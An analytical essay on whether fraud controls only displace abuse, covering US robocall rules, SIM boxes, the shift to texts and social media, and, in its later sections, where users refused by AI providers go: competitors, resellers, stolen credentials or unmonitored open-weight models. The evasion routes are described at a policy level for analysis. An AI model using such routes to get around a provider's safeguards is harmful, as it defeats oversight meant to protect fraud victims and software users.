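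Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8 percent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. A modest rise in the reporting rate could therefore look like a large rise in fraud. The FTC also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown, so that year's figures are somewhat too low.

The $3.5 billion figure is a poor test of the phone rules because it includes scams that began by text, email or social media. Losses to all types of fraud that began with a phone call came to $1.1 billion in 2025. In the first half of that year, they were 16 percent higher than in the first half of 2024, according to Murray and colleagues. The average victim of a scam call lost $3,690 in the first half of 2025. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) gives an average of $3,973 for the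 first half of 2026. These figures can't rule out that losses would have risen even faster without the rules.

### From foreign carriers to SIM boxes

Foreign scammers have usually reached American phones through small internet-phone companies and a US gateway provider, which now has to follow the FCC's rules on signing, tracing and blocking calls. A SIM box avoids the gateway. The scammer sends the call over the internet to a box in, say, a rented flat in New Jersey, and the box dials the victim with one of its SIM cards, as a local subscriber would.

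In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 SIM boxes and 100,000 SIM cards at sites around New York. It linked them to anonymous threats against officials, not to scams, but the equipment can be used for either. If each card placed 50 calls a day, the network could have made 5 million calls a day, about 4 percent of all US robocalls. The seizure is evidence that SIM boxes operate on a large scale inside the country, but we can't tell from it how many scammers switched to them because of the FCC's rules. Nobody seems to have published a count of scam calls made through SIM boxes.

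SIM boxes are more expensive than internet calling. Suppose an operator pays $15 a month for each card, and people answer 50 of its calls a day. Each answered call then costs one cent, 20 times the price of a six-second internet call at half a cent a minute. Saunders and Frascella thought a campaign with one success in half a million calls could be profitable at internet prices. Through the SIM box, those calls would cost $5,000, well above the $1,835 that the median victim of phone fraud lost in 2025, so the campaign would lose money.

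A SIM box operator also needs equipment and a person in the United States, and police can seize the equipment and arrest the person. Carriers can look for SIM cards that never move, receive hardly any calls and are in the same place as a hundred others. A scammer forced to switch from a gateway provider to a SIM box is therefore worse off, even though the calls continue.

### From mass calls to chosen victims

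A scammer who pays more for each call has a reason to choose victims more carefully. If a scam makes $1,835 per victim, it breaks even at one success in about 184,000 answered calls when each call costs one cent, and at one in 3.7 million at internet prices. Stolen personal data and a live caller can raise the success rate far above either figure.

Some evidence points to such a shift. The Industry Traceback Group's traces of live calls more than doubled in 2024, though the group had also begun to look for them. The median loss to phone fraud rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025, much faster than inflation. But better scripts, cloned voices and leaked data would have made targeted calls attractive even if mass calling had stayed cheap, so the phone rules can't explain all of the change.

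### From calls to texts and messaging apps

Automated texts grew from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Svaldi, in *Robocalls and spam still a scourge*, cites another PIRG study that found about 19 billion a month in early 2025, compared with 2 billion unwanted calls. The steep growth may have ended by then, but December is hard to compare with other months because it is a busy time for shopping messages.

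Texts face weaker rules than calls. The FCC has declined to require signatures on them, no register like the Robocall Mitigation Database covers the companies that carry them, and no federal rule requires the industry's checks on senders. Carriers must block ordinary texts from numbers that should never send any, but this rule doesn't cover iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard replacing ordinary texting on many phones.

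By the FTC's count, email was the most common way scammers contacted people in 2024, followed by phone calls and then texts. In 2025 texts came first, according to FTC testimony to Congress. But among people who lost money, texts accounted for only 7 percent of reports and phone calls for 11 percent, while social media accounted for 28 percent. Losses that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. WhatsApp, which lets scammers call or text without using the phone companies' systems, accounted for $425 million, according to the trade site PPC Land.

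Phone losses rose along with social media losses, when they should have fallen if the phone rules had simply pushed scammers onto social media. Social media also attracts scammers for reasons unrelated to the FCC. They can buy advertisements aimed at a chosen age group, or spend weeks building a friendship. About half of all reported losses in 2025 came from investment scams, which work much better through a slowly built friendship than through a recorded message.

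Many scams also use several channels. *Robocalls* describes victims in Japan who got an international phone call and then moved to a video chat on the messaging app Line. A statistic that records only the first contact would count the whole loss as phone fraud.

Fraud can also move in the other direction, from texts to calls. In the Philippines, text scams reportedly fell in 2025, while scam calls rose by 78 percent in the third quarter. Scammers seem to use whichever channel reaches victims most cheaply, and that channel differs from one country to another.

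### When displacement still protects people

The share of harm that a measure prevents is roughly

1 − m × r

Here m is the share of scammers who switch to another route, and r is the harm they do there as a fraction of the harm they did before. If all of them switch and do as much harm as before, the measure prevents nothing. If 80 percent switch and do half as much harm, it prevents 60 percent of the original harm.

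A robocaller who loses one small provider and signs up with another the next day has an r close to 1. When the FCC was considering its customer checks, state attorneys general warned that lighter duties for small providers would make those firms even more attractive to scammers (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls*). The move to SIM boxes has a lower r, at least for crude mass campaigns, because switching makes many of them unprofitable.

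No study appears to have measured m or r for American phone rules. The closest good evidence comes from "booters", websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. Like small phone companies, booters are cheap to start and easy to replace. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks before and after police action. Closing a single booter brought only a brief drop. After the FBI closed several at once and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Evidently some customers did not switch right away, even though other booters were still running. By this reasoning, removing 1,203 phone companies in one day should reduce fraud more than removing them over a year, though many of those companies may have carried no scams.

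### Where do refused AI users go?

If a model provider refuses someone service, they can try a competitor within minutes, buy access from a reseller, steal another customer's credentials or run an open-weight model. Resellers and stolen credentials cost money but preserve access to the strongest models, which is why the firms that copied Claude worked so hard to replace their banned accounts.

Criminals seem to value that access. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that Xanthorox, a hacking tool sold as a private, custom-built AI, actually ran on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. The Russian state-linked group in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report likewise used Claude, although it could have downloaded a free model.

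Others have already switched to open-weight models. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that malicious software, which it linked to the Russian group APT28, got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. The software reached Qwen through the hosting company Hugging Face, which could still refuse the customer. When a group runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the group has a log of its use.

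For the same reason, known cases can't show which models abusers prefer. Anthropic finds abuse of Claude and Google finds abuse of Gemini, but abuse of a privately run model surfaces only if investigators seize a computer or find the model's name in captured code. The published cases prove that some capable groups still choose commercial models, but they provide little evidence of how many have left.

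An abuser who leaves a policed API for an open-weight model gives up more when the gap in ability is larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. The gap in a particular skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network, may be larger or smaller than the average across general tests.

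### Which misuse can provider duties reduce?

The pessimistic conclusion that duties on model providers only push abuse elsewhere is largely right for scam scripts and phishing messages. Open-weight models have written fluent, polite English for years, so a gap of a few months makes no difference to the fake Coinbase script. The fraudster needs the text once and can produce it on a rented machine for a few cents. Both m and r are close to 1.

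Refusal may even make matters slightly worse, because the fraudster moves from a company that keeps records to a computer that nobody monitors. Scammers who switch from phone calls to WhatsApp similarly escape the Industry Traceback Group's reach. A provider might learn more by quietly watching a suspicious account for a week than by closing it at once, though it risks aiding the fraud in the meantime.

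The optimistic conclusion, that delay, cost and lost ability still protect victims, holds best where the newest models can do something older ones can't. Finding unknown flaws in software is the clearest case. Suppose open-weight models match a new commercial model's skill after six months, and in that time defenders use the commercial model to repair 60 percent of the flaws it can find. Attackers who then switch to the open-weight model will find only the other 40 percent. The delay permanently prevents attacks on the repaired flaws, but if defenders repair nothing, it only postpones the attacks by six months. Delaying access to help with biological weapons works the same way, but there is no equivalent of a quick software repair, so a delay of months protects people less unless governments use it to improve detection and treatment.

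Provider duties work best against bulk copying, because a copier who wants a particular model can't use an open-weight one instead. The copier needs access to a model from one of a few companies, directly or through a reseller. If one provider tightens its checks, the traffic can move to a competitor's model, but if all of them do, every route becomes more expensive. Limiting copying would also help with other misuse, since copying is one way weaker models catch up. Slowing it could lengthen the delay before they do, and the case for protecting software depends on that delay.

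Cloned voices fall in between. An organised gang can set up an open-weight voice model once and use it for thousands of calls. An amateur who wants to imitate one person for one evening may give up if the easy commercial services ask for the speaker's consent. But a refusal from one service might not have stopped the acquaintance who made the fake Biden recording for Kramer.

| Misuse | Best alternative after a refusal | What the abuser loses | Likely effect of provider duties |
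|---|---|---|---|
| Scam scripts and phishing messages | Open-weight model | Almost nothing | Abuse moves |
| Cloned voices | Open-weight voice model | Some time and convenience | Amateurs may stop; gangs move |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Stolen access, or the best open-weight model | Some months of progress | Delay, which helps if defenders use it |
| Copying a leading model | Reseller, or another leading provider | Money, time and some of the data | Less copying, if all the leading providers act |

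Most of the table is based on reasoning about what abusers need, because nobody has yet measured where users go after AI providers refuse them. If one provider closed a group of fraudulent accounts and shared the payment details, the others could count how many of the same customers appeared on their own services within a month. The count would be a minimum for m, because it would miss anyone who had changed cards or moved to a private machine.
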